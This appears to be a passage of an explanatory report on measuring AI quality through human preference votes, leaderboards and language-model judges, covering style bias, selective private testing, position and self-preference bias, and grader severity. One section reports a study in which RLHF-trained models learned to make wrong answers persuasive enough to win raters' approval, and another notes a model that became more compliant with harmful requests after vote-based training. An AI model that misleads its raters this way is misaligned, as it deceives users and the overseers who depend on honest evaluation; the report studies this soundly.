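The result about expectations is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could occur even if everyone's final rating were correct. Suppose two people use a model that deserves 5 out of 7. One expected a 6 and the other a 4, but both give it a 5 in the end. The first lowers her rating and reports that the model fell short of her expectations, while the second raises his and reports that it exceeded them. Expectations would predict the change perfectly, even though both people judged the model accurately.

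The result about quality has a different weakness, which is that it relies on noisy scores from GPT-5. Three people rescored 54 pieces of work for each task, and GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.575 with their average for the pictures, but only 0.171 for the messages and 0.156 for the phrases. The people did not agree closely with one another (0.387, 0.280 and 0.226), so the tasks themselves may have been hard to score. Noisy scores make a real connection look weaker. If the scores had a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, and true quality had a correlation of 0.5 with the change in ratings, the scores would be expected to have a correlation of only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 with the change, provided that the scoring errors were unrelated to people's impressions. A study of 162 people would detect a correlation that small only about half the time. The scores were not pure noise, though, because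 they did distinguish strong models from weak ones.

The claim about leaderboards also goes beyond the experiment, because arenas hide the models' names until after the vote, and no participant in the experiment compared two unnamed answers. The findings apply more directly to satisfaction surveys and to rating buttons inside a named product, where users know what they are rating. Morabito and colleagues recommend either hiding the model's identity or measuring what users expect of it, but note that hiding the name doesn't help if users can recognise the model from its answers.

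Some of Arena's data could be a sign that voters recognise a model's style. In March 2026 the site began turning a tenth of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Voters may have recognised a familiar style, but those models may also have been better at continuing a conversation begun by a similar model. Voters also favoured the answer on the left. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

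### What hiding the names leaves

Voters can still see an answer's length and layout. Huang and colleagues had ten AI systems each train a chatbot from the same starting model, then asked people at a machine-learning conference and online to compare the results. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

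*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, and answers with a vocabulary one standard deviation more varied had 17% higher odds, after controlling for the models' identities and the other measured features. In an otherwise even contest, these differences would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 53% and 54% respectively. That is a small difference for one vote, but a model that always uses a lot of bold text could gain a little from every comparison.

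These associations don't prove that voters are biased, because a longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs. Among the shorter answers on Compar:IA, one extra standard deviation of length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning, compared with 6% among the longer ones. This could be because very short answers often leave out something important, or because voters took length as a sign of effort and stopped noticing it beyond a certain point.

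Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. It was associated with 16% higher odds of a response winning when people voted after a single question, but only 3% higher odds when they had asked at least two. Perhaps people who keep talking to a model pay more attention to what it has written. Zilinskas and colleagues are rightly cautious about this explanation, because users choose whether to continue, and those who do may differ in other ways.

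Tone is harder to measure than layout. Suppose one answer firmly states the wrong deadline, while another correctly explains that the deadline depends on who issued the fine. Ruth may prefer the first because it sounds more certain. She may also prefer an answer that agrees with her that the fine was unfair. To identify either preference as an error, a researcher must know what is true and, for the second, what Ruth already believed. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for how confident an answer sounded or whether it agreed with the voter.

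The way people rate can also make length less important. *SocialArena* (2026) had people compare short role-playing replies against detailed criteria and justify every choice, and the longer reply won only 51% of comparisons. The criteria and justifications may have reduced the effect of length, but so may the shortness of the replies, and the figure doesn't show which mattered.

### Adjusting a ranking for style

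In 2024 the research group behind Chatbot Arena began to adjust its rankings for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds a term for each style feature to the Bradley-Terry model. With length alone, the formula is

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + *g* × (difference in length).

The computer estimates *g* from all the votes at the same time as the models' strengths, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths. For the difference in length, LMSYS divides the gap between the two answers by their combined length. An answer of 40 words against one of 20 therefore counts as a difference of 20/60, or 0.33, while 520 words against 500 counts as only 0.02. (The site actually counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

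Length had by far the largest effect of the four features LMSYS tested. After LMSYS adjusted for all four, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025.

The adjustment may remove differences in quality along with bias. Suppose long answers win more often only because they are more likely to mention the deadline for an appeal. The formula includes length but not whether the answer mentions the deadline, so it attributes the extra wins to length and lowers the ratings of models that write complete answers. LMSYS similarly warned that its analysis was observational and that answers which explain their reasoning may be both longer and better.

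Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjustment makes a ranking more accurate. Their full adjustment, for formatting, length and language, moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. They then compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of what models can do. Across 38 models, the correlation with the index was 0.72 for the unadjusted ranking, 0.70 for the ranking adjusted only for formatting, and 0.64 for the fully adjusted one. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven capability measures that covered enough models, though chance could explain each of these differences.

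There is no evidence here that adjustment brings a ranking closer to a ranking by capability. Tests of capability may also miss qualities that make an answer good, such as how easy it is to follow. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings, which at least lets readers see which models' positions depend on the adjustment.

A randomised experiment would be more informative. A researcher could take an answer, put the key words of one copy in bold, and show each version to different voters against the same rival answer. Any difference in vote share beyond chance would then be due to the bold text. Length is harder to test this way because adding words usually adds content too.

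Even a good estimate of voters' preferences may not apply to other voters or questions. Huang and colleagues ran two rounds of voting a few days apart. Between the rounds, the estimated effect of length rose from 0.17 to 0.39, while that of bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. The estimates are imprecise, so some of the change may be due to chance. Still, a developer who used the first round's figures to adjust the second round's results could have corrected too little for length and too much for bold text.

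### Testing many versions and publishing one

Developers can also influence a ranking by choosing what to submit. Singh and colleagues found that Arena let developers test unreleased models privately and publish only the results they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the lead-up to Llama 4's release in 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

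A published score that is the highest of several tends to be too high, because each score is partly luck. Suppose a developer submits ten identical versions of a model, and chance gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 15 points above the model's true rating. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them.

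Arena replied that the confidence intervals of those two ratings overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer who publishes only the better score benefits from that noise. The dispute is mainly about how large this benefit is. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and put it at about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that the size of the gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' ratings varied. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would shrink as new votes arrived.

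New votes are a good way to correct for luck, because a version that scored well in private testing by luck will probably do worse afterwards. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several versions privately, but the site marks a model's score as preliminary until it has received enough votes after release.

New votes don't correct a preference that the voters share. If Meta had tested 27 versions and chosen the one with the most appealing style, later voters would probably have liked it too. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its highly ranked Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly downloadable version. The Decoder reported that Arena's operators think it is "a positive thing" if testing helps developers meet millions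 of people's preferences. They are right when people prefer better answers, but people may also prefer an answer because they haven't noticed it is wrong.

### Training on raters' mistakes

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Raters approve 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, which makes 54 + 12 = 66 approvals. After training on their ratings, the model still gets 60 right, but it explains its wrong answers so persuasively that raters approve 60% of them. Approvals rise to 54 + 24 = 78, which makes the model seem better, while the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 18% to 31%.

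*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported a case in which people's approval was a poor measure of correctness. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a form of training on people's preferences. When researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers to questions, or for programs that passed every test, its accuracy rose, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. When they instead used an imperfect reward of the kind that preference training relies on, approval rose much more, and people approved a larger share of the wrong answers. The model apparently learned to exploit the raters' weaknesses, although nobody had asked it to deceive them.

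Huang and colleagues' more recent experiment gives mixed evidence about the effects of training on votes. They gave each of the ten AI systems the first-round votes on its own chatbot and three more days to improve it. The style-adjusted ratings of eight chatbots rose relative to a reference model trained by Nvidia. Scores on standard tests changed little, and these changes were unrelated to the changes in ratings across the ten chatbots.

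The chatbot that improved most had been giving very short answers. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its score rose from 207 points behind the reference model to 35. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it would now win about 45% of votes against the reference model instead of 23%, if their answers had the same style. The improvement may well be real, because a 61-token answer can easily leave out something the user needs. Another chatbot gained 98 points without writing longer answers.

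A third chatbot gained 68 points but also became much more willing to help with harmful requests. Its score on a test of this rose from 2.6 to 24.5, where higher is worse. Its voters judged answers to their own questions, so they may never have seen the harmful answers. Every system received extra training time as well as the votes, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of any change the votes caused.

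In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for the factual accuracy of answers as well as people's preferences. This could help assess claims that someone can check, but it would not show whether an answer was unkind or a plan was unwise.

### Time, knowledge and tools

Some errors come from careless reading, so Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. They also slipped in comparisons in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 tests. This shows that voters were paying attention, but not that they could recognise a persuasive mistake, because a wrong deadline is much harder to notice than an answer about cookery under a question about parking.

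More time would help Ruth only if she had some way to check the answers. If she doesn't know the rules on appeals, she could read the answers for an hour and still prefer the wrong one. A parking lawyer might see the mistake at once, and Ruth could find it herself with a copy of the rules. The most useful tool for checking a program is often a set of tests, because code that looks neat may fail when it runs.

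Experts and tools change which errors raters make, but don't remove all of them. A lawyer who already knows what a sentence means may not notice that it would confuse a nervous driver. The developer could ask the lawyer whether the legal advice is correct and the driver whether she could follow it, instead of asking both which answer is better.

Arenas can also record what people do with an answer. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Its rankings take into account whether users download the files an agent makes or ask it to try again. A user who downloads a file presumably expects to use it, so a download may reveal more than a quick vote. But users may not notice a mistake in a file until after they download it, so downloads can be as misinformed as votes.

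### Disagreement without error

Raters can also disagree when nobody has made a mistake. One may want three lines that tell her what to do, while another wants to understand the whole procedure. In Morabito and colleagues' study, people agreed more closely about how well a picture matched its target than about which phrases were funny, and people can differ about that without being wrong.

A ranking can make a difference in taste look like a difference in quality. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and 60% of voters like detailed answers while 40% like short ones. The model that writes detailed answers will win 60% of the votes, which puts it about 70 Elo points ahead. If more people who like short answers start voting, its lead could disappear even though neither model has changed.

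Different tastes can also produce votes that no set of ratings fits. Imagine three equal groups of voters and three models:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of the voters prefer AI model A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley-Terry model gives A, B and C the same rating and predicts an even split in every contest, rather than the actual split of two to one. The ratings don't show this cycle, even though every voter has a clear and consistent preference.

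One way to distinguish taste from error is to tell a rater the relevant facts and ask again. If Ruth preferred the first answer because it sounded certain, and changes her mind on learning that it gives the wrong deadline, her first verdict was a mistake. If she knows that both answers are correct and still prefers the shorter one, that is probably her taste. The developer could also show her the same pair several times without new information, and if her choice keeps changing, it is mostly noise.

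Ruth and Sam's disagreements show that at least 5% of their verdicts were wrong only if each answer has one correct label. That assumption is reasonable when they are judging whether the deadline is right. If they are judging which answer they like better, they could disagree about all 100 answers without either being wrong. The developer could then satisfy both by giving Ruth short answers and Sam long ones, but he would still have to give them the same deadline.

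## How far can a language model serve as the rater?

Ratings from people are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers now use a language model as the judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports more than 110,000 requests to such judges for about $460, less than half a cent each. A model judge is also easier to test than Ruth. It can score the same answer many times with no memory of its earlier scores, so a researcher can change one thing about the answer and see whether the verdict changes.

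### From a prompt to a score

The developer writes a prompt that contains the question, one or more answers, and usually a rubric, a written description of what to reward. He asks the model to score an answer or to choose between two. A short program called a parser then finds the verdict in the model's reply and records it. He can also set the "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At a temperature of 0 the model usually gives the same reply to the same prompt, and at higher settings its verdicts vary more.

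The parser can also introduce errors. Suppose it can read 80 of 100 replies, 40 for A and 40 for B, and records the other 20 as votes for A. A then seems to win by 60 to 40.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of model judges debate their verdicts. When a weak judge debated a strong one, accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the first round and the last. But the parser had counted any first-round reply it couldn't read as a vote for A, and the researchers had not saved the replies. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from judges whose first replies were unreadable, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how much came from the debate itself.

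The prompt also affects how much checking the model does. Sunkavalli limited each reply to 100 tokens, which left little room for reasons. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, turned off or restricted the reasoning that some models can do before they reply. Both studies therefore mostly measured quick verdicts, and the same models might do better if they could work through an answer first.

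### Swapping the order

Some model judges favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. To test for this position bias, the developer asks the model to compare the same two answers twice, swapping their order the second time. If the model chooses answer A the first time and answer B the second, one of the verdicts is wrong, unless the answers are equally good.

Model judges became popular in 2023, after research introduced Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. Norman and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which swapping the order of the two answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 judges from nine providers, and measured the effect of swapping on 17 of them. Swapping changed 3.5% to 19% of verdicts on MT-Bench, and 2% to 38% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. Position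 bias is now small in some of the best models, but it has not disappeared.

These are some of the results from JudgeBench, where a consistency of 1 would mean that the judge always repeated its verdict:

| Model judge | Consistency when repeated | Verdicts changed by swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% |
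| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.915 | 21.9% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally consistent when given the same request repeatedly, but when the order changed, Qwen changed its verdict 18 times as often as Gemini. A developer who only repeated his requests would have missed this difference in position bias, because repeating a request in the same order also repeats the effect of position.

Norman and colleagues also report how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. For Qwen on MT-Bench, the difference was 19.2 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that swapping the order of the answers changed 18.9% of its verdicts. If a judge sees every pair in both orders and always picks a winner, only the pairs on which its verdict changes can move the share away from 50%, and they can move it by at most half of 18.9, or about 9.5 points. Ties or a different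 method of calculation may explain the discrepancy. The changed verdicts are enough to show that Qwen was biased.

A developer can cancel the effect of position by having the model judge each pair of answers in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie. But this doesn't show which answer was better in the pairs where the verdict changed, just as removing the company names from Ruth's screen didn't make her a better judge of parking advice.

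### Testing for length

Human voters in Huang and colleagues' arena chose the longer answer 72% of the time. To see whether model judges also favour longer answers, Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which is almost no relationship and much weaker than the length and style effects that researchers had reported in 2023.

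A low correlation doesn't prove that a judge ignores length. If the longer answers in a test are usually worse because they ramble, a fair judge will tend to choose the shorter ones, and a judge that favours neither length is overrating the longer ones. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of instructions, and they warn against concluding that length is no longer a concern.

Yang and colleagues tested length bias more directly by adding the same harmless padding to answers from LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to be difficult for judges. Their measure of length bias was 0.547 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, but only about 0.13 for several versions of the larger MiniMax M2. Length therefore seems to bias strong judges less than weak ones, though padding could still affect the strong judges' verdicts.

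### When a model judges its own answers

A language model asked to compare its own answers with another model's may favour its own. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported this bias in their 2024 paper *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*.

One way to test for self-preference is to have two models judge the same pairs of answers, one written by each. Suppose model X chooses its own answer in 60 of 100 pairs, while model Y chooses X's answer in 45. The gap of 15 could arise because X favours its own answers, because Y does the same, or both. It could also arise because X writes in a style it prefers and would choose answers in that style whoever wrote them.

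When a model X rates its own answers favourably, the cause is easier to find if someone can check the answers. If X approves more of its own wrong answers than other judges do, but is not as lenient towards another model's equally wrong answers, it overrates its own. This may still not be favouritism. If X has wrongly learned that drivers have 28 days to appeal a fine, it will put that deadline in its answer and later approve it, but it would also approve the same mistake in anyone else's answer.

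None of the three 2026 audits shows how strong self-preference is in recent models. Sunkavalli's judges scored student essays, and neither Norman and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested for self-preference. Developers have good reason not to let a judge rank its own answers until someone has tested that judge for this bias.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Two judges can agree about which answers are better but disagree about how many points they deserve. Psychologists call this difference severity, and Sunkavalli measured it in twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. Each model scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. They scored every essay three times.

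The paper is a single-author preprint that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards, but the evidence for this timing is in files that Sunkavalli controls. The scores and code are public, so others can at least repeat the calculations.

ENEM essays receive up to 200 points for each of five skills, or 1,000 in all. The most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored essays 30 points above their human scores on average, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below, a difference of 219 points. The two models' scores had nearly the same correlation with the human scores, 0.50 and 0.53. Across all twelve models, the correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. Subtracting the same number of points from every essay does not change the correlation,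 so a developer who chose a judge by correlation alone would miss the largest difference between the models.

Severity also accounted for much of the error. Claude Sonnet 4.6's root mean squared error was 243 points. Removing its average bias of 189 would leave

√(243² − 189²) ≈ 153 points.

Llama's error was 183 points, and removing its bias of 30 points would reduce that to about 181. The harshest judge would therefore become more accurate than the most lenient if the developer could correct both judges' biases.

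The ENEM scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and nobody has published who marked each one. The scores are therefore better evidence that the models differ from one another than that any one of them is too harsh. The English essays allow a firmer comparison because two trained raters marked each one. Those raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the averages of the eleven models were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven raters will usually be more spread out than two, but after allowing for this, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters.

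Sunkavalli also tested whether severity depended on the wording of the rubric. Rewording the Portuguese rubric hardly changed the judges' order from most lenient to harshest (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order), but rewording the English rubric changed it considerably (0.56). A developer who edits a rubric may therefore have to measure a judge's severity again.

A judge may also be harsher towards some essays than others. On average, the models gave the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points more than their human scores, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Part of this pattern comes from noise in the human scores. An essay with a very low score may have had an unusually strict marker, so a second marker will probably give it a higher score.

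To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the models' scores with the other rater's. In two of the four sets, the models still scored weak essays too generously relative to strong ones. This pattern was absent in one of the remaining sets and reversed in the other.

The large differences in severity did not clearly change which model agreed best with people. Sunkavalli estimated each model's bias on half the ENEM essays, removed it from the model's scores for the other half, and ranked the models again by their agreement with the human scores. Sixteen pairs of models changed places in the ranking, but the largest change in agreement was 0.029, far below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The test was cautious and could have missed moderate changes.

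### Correcting a harsh judge

Severity matters more when a decision depends on the score. If an essay needed 600 points to pass, Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges, would have failed 56% of all the ENEM essays even though human raters had scored them high enough to pass.

Sunkavalli tried calibrating each judge with a reference sample of essays that people had scored. Subtracting the judge's average bias reduced the typical error across all twelve models from 191 points to 167 with ten reference essays, and to 160 with a hundred. A method that could also stretch or compress the scale reduced the error to 154, but the improvement over subtraction alone was too small to be sure of. These tests were not part of the original plan.

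Calibration cut the share of essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. But the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so it still misjudged about a quarter of them. Sunkavalli concluded that none of the twelve models was fit to make such decisions alone. That seems right for this exam, though some of the remaining disagreement may come from errors in the human scores.

### One impression behind five scores

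A judge who likes an essay's style may also give it too many points for grammar and argument. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It is hard to measure because good writers are often good at several things, so high scores on every skill may be correct.

Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each sub-score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the skill. He then checked whether essays that scored higher than predicted on one skill, such as grammar, also tended to score higher than predicted on the others. The average correlation between these differences was 0.26 for the twelve language models and about 0.15 for trained people, which suggested that the language models had a stronger halo effect.

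But the models had scored Portuguese essays on five skills, while the people had scored English essays on a different list. When Sunkavalli had the models score the same English essays on the same list as the people, the result reversed. In one set of essays, the typical model's correlation was 0.19, and the two human raters' were 0.36 and 0.47. In the other, the figures were 0.37 for the models and 0.53 and 0.59 for the people.

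Sunkavalli doesn't claim that the models have the weaker halo either. The same human raters had scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when the calculation left the models out, so the measure depends heavily on the method of calculation. Sunkavalli also ran the second comparison only after seeing the result of the first. Whether model judges have a stronger halo than trained people is still unresolved.

A developer can reduce the halo without settling that question by having the model score each skill in a separate request. When six cheaper models did this, with the whole essay included in each request, the typical correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six models. This takes five times as many requests, which may be worth the cost if a student will use the sub-scores to decide what to practise.

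### When the judge changes

Companies often replace their models, and a new version may mark differently. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and average severity changed in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ENEM essays 45 points more than Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.6 gave them 133 points less than Sonnet 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave 125 points more than Nova Lite, Llama 4 gave 71 less than Llama 3.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 19 less than Opus 4.5.

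A school's average would therefore fall by 133 points if it switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, even if its students wrote just as well. Calibrating each version separately with a hundred essays removed this false decline on average. The school may not be able to switch back, since Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study. All the models ran on Amazon's servers, so the comparison cannot separate a change in a model from a change in the software that runs it.

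Sunkavalli predicted that a new version could change severity while its agreement with people stayed the same, so developers who tracked only agreement would miss the change. This prediction failed, because agreement changed detectably in four of the five pairs.

Scoring a fixed set of essays with both versions was still a better way to notice a change, because it also showed the size and direction of the shift. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two versions of Opus took about a hundred essays.

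### Are newer judges better?

Model judges have become much better at spotting wrong answers over a few years. Norman and colleagues tested them on JudgeBench, where the judge chooses the better of two answers to questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) was right on 67% of the questions, GPT-4.1 (2025) on 75%, and GPT-5.4 (2026) on 81%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also from 2026, were right on about 96%.

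Moving to the next larger or newer model may not improve the ratings. Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four sets of judgements. Of the 18 steps they tested from one model to the next, only two brought a clear gain, and both were from the smallest Qwen3 to the second smallest. No MiniMax release was detectably better than the one before. The tests could have missed small gains, but a developer shouldn't assume that the latest release will judge their material better.

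A judge that predicts people's preferences well may still be bad at spotting mistakes. MT-Bench records which of two answers experts preferred. Norman and colleagues' 21 judges each agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of the pairs where the experts had a preference, so this test hardly separated them. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. The developer who wants a model to check deadlines should therefore test it on deadlines, even if it predicts Ruth's votes very well.

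Norman and colleagues think that even 85% overstates how well the judges did on MT-Bench, because kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was only between 0.38 and 0.51. But if chance agreement was about one-third, as they suggest, 85% agreement would give a kappa of

(0.85 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78.

Their percentages leave out the pairs that experts called ties, but kappa includes them. Kappa is probably so low mainly because the judges and experts often disagreed about which pairs were ties. If so, the judges were better at choosing a winner than at recognising a tie.

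### Asking again, or asking several models

In Sunkavalli's study, asking a model for each verdict several times made the scores steadier but barely more accurate. Nine of the twelve model judges were fairly consistent after one score, and the other three after two. Much of their remaining variation came from the temperature setting.

When the judge scored the same essay repeatedly, the variance between its scores averaged about 1,900. Averaging three scores reduces this to about 630. The typical error of those averages was 191 points, and averaging endlessly many scores would only reduce it to about √(191² − 630), or 189. The remaining error comes from bias and from errors the judge repeats each time it reads the same essay. On the English essays, the best model was closer to the human scores than the two trained raters were to each other in only one of four sets.

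Yang and colleagues found the same problem with majority votes. They asked each model for several verdicts on each LLMBar question, at a temperature high enough for the verdicts to vary. The correlation between a model's errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. By the formula for averaging raters who share errors, five votes are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes when the correlation is 0.95, and about 1.3 when it is 0.7.

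The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five. Because the model was right less than half the time, Condorcet's theorem implies that the majority would have been less accurate than a single vote if the votes had been independent. Its accuracy instead changed little, as one would expect if the model mostly repeated its answers.

For a better judge, shared errors remove most of the benefit of voting. If a model is right 80% of the time, the majority of five independent votes would be right 94% of the time. Yang and colleagues used a formula in which the chance of a correct verdict varies by question and moves closer to 0% or 100% as the correlation between votes rises. At a correlation of 0.7, the model gets most questions right nearly every time and most of the others wrong nearly every time, so the majority is right only about 81% of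 the time. The formula's predictions were typically within one percentage point of the results from real votes, while predictions that assumed independence were off by 8 or 9 points.

Those correlations are between repeated votes by the same model. Different models should share fewer errors, and Yang and colleagues also tried panels of models from different companies. These panels did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent, so the models still shared some errors. Such a panel can still beat most of its members, particularly if they fail on different kinds of question.

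Sunkavalli's scores show how a mixed panel can share a bias. Eleven of the twelve models scored ENEM essays more harshly than the human raters did. If the developer averaged all twelve, the panel's scores would be about 88 points below the human scores. On the English essays, all eleven models were harsher than the trained raters in every one of the four sets, so the shared harshness is probably not specific to the ENEM scores. The models may have learned similar standards from similar text, and the prompt they shared may also have made them all strict.

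Before paying for a panel, the developer could test the candidate judges on a reference sample and see which answers each one gets wrong. If two miss the false deadline, he gains little by including both. A weaker judge that catches it may add more to the panel than a stronger one that makes the same mistakes as the others.

### Anthropic's index of its own research

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced an index that uses model ratings to measure how much of the company's AI research its own model, Claude, does. The index may influence public policy. Anthropic said the public needs such information as the world considers slowing AI development.

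The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, work reaches AL4, or "leads", when AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

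*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic made the measurement. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude judge then assigned the levels of AI contribution.

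Using a separate judge is a useful check because it may catch accounts that the first model's evidence doesn't support. But two copies of Claude probably share many errors. If both tend to treat a task as led by AI whenever AI wrote most of the code, the judge will approve the mistake. Self-preference could also raise the figure, because Claude is rating work by Claude, though a strict reading of "most of a task" could lower it.

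The 26% figure also depends on where the judge draws the line between AL4 and AL3, in which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Suppose another 20% of the work falls just short of AL4. A slightly more lenient judge might rate half of it AL4, and the index would rise to 36% even though nobody at Anthropic had changed how they worked.

Claude's severity affects the rise since February less, provided that the same version rated both months with the same instructions. It could then exaggerate the increase but could not create one if nothing had changed. If the versions differed, part of the rise could come from the change of rater, as with the essays.

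Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method for this measurement and that using AI to evaluate AI work carries risk. The company plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside it, with access to its internal data, and monitor measures like this one.

Asking staff how much AI does would not be an easy substitute. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey about the use of the company's models, and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Some software developers, for example, thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed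 them down.

The outside evaluators could instead take a random sample of the July tasks, read the original records, and assign levels before they saw Claude's. They could also give the judge some records twice, once naming Claude as the author of the work and once naming a person. If the levels changed with the name, the evaluators would know that the judge was biased, even if they could not agree on who had led the work.

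## How can ratings be corrected when right answers are scarce or missing?

If outside evaluators label a random sample of Anthropic's tasks, they will have a small set of verdicts they trust and a much larger set from Claude that may be biased. The developer comparing parking chatbots is in the same position if he can pay a lawyer to check a few hundred answers but needs ratings of many thousands. He can use the lawyer's labels to correct the other ratings, but every method assumes that something is the same in both sets. If that assumption is false, the correction can make the ratings worse.

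### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a model judge passes or fails each answer. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. The lawyer labels a reference sample, and the developer finds that the judge passes 90% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7.

Every answer that passes is either good and rightly passed or bad and wrongly passed, so

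observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

If *J* stands for sensitivity + specificity − 1, this rearranges to

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ *J*.

If 60% of a chatbot's answers are good, and the judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, it passes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of all answers. The formula corrects this to (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 60%.

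Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. In the second case, the judge's verdicts contain no information about quality, and the formula has no solution because it divides by zero.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with these same error rates to show that the raw score is too high when fewer than 75% of a model's answers are good and too low when more are. If the share of good answers rises by 10 points, the raw score rises by only 6. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same relationship to the pass mark. A developer who requires at least 60% of answers to be good can require the judge to pass at least 66%.

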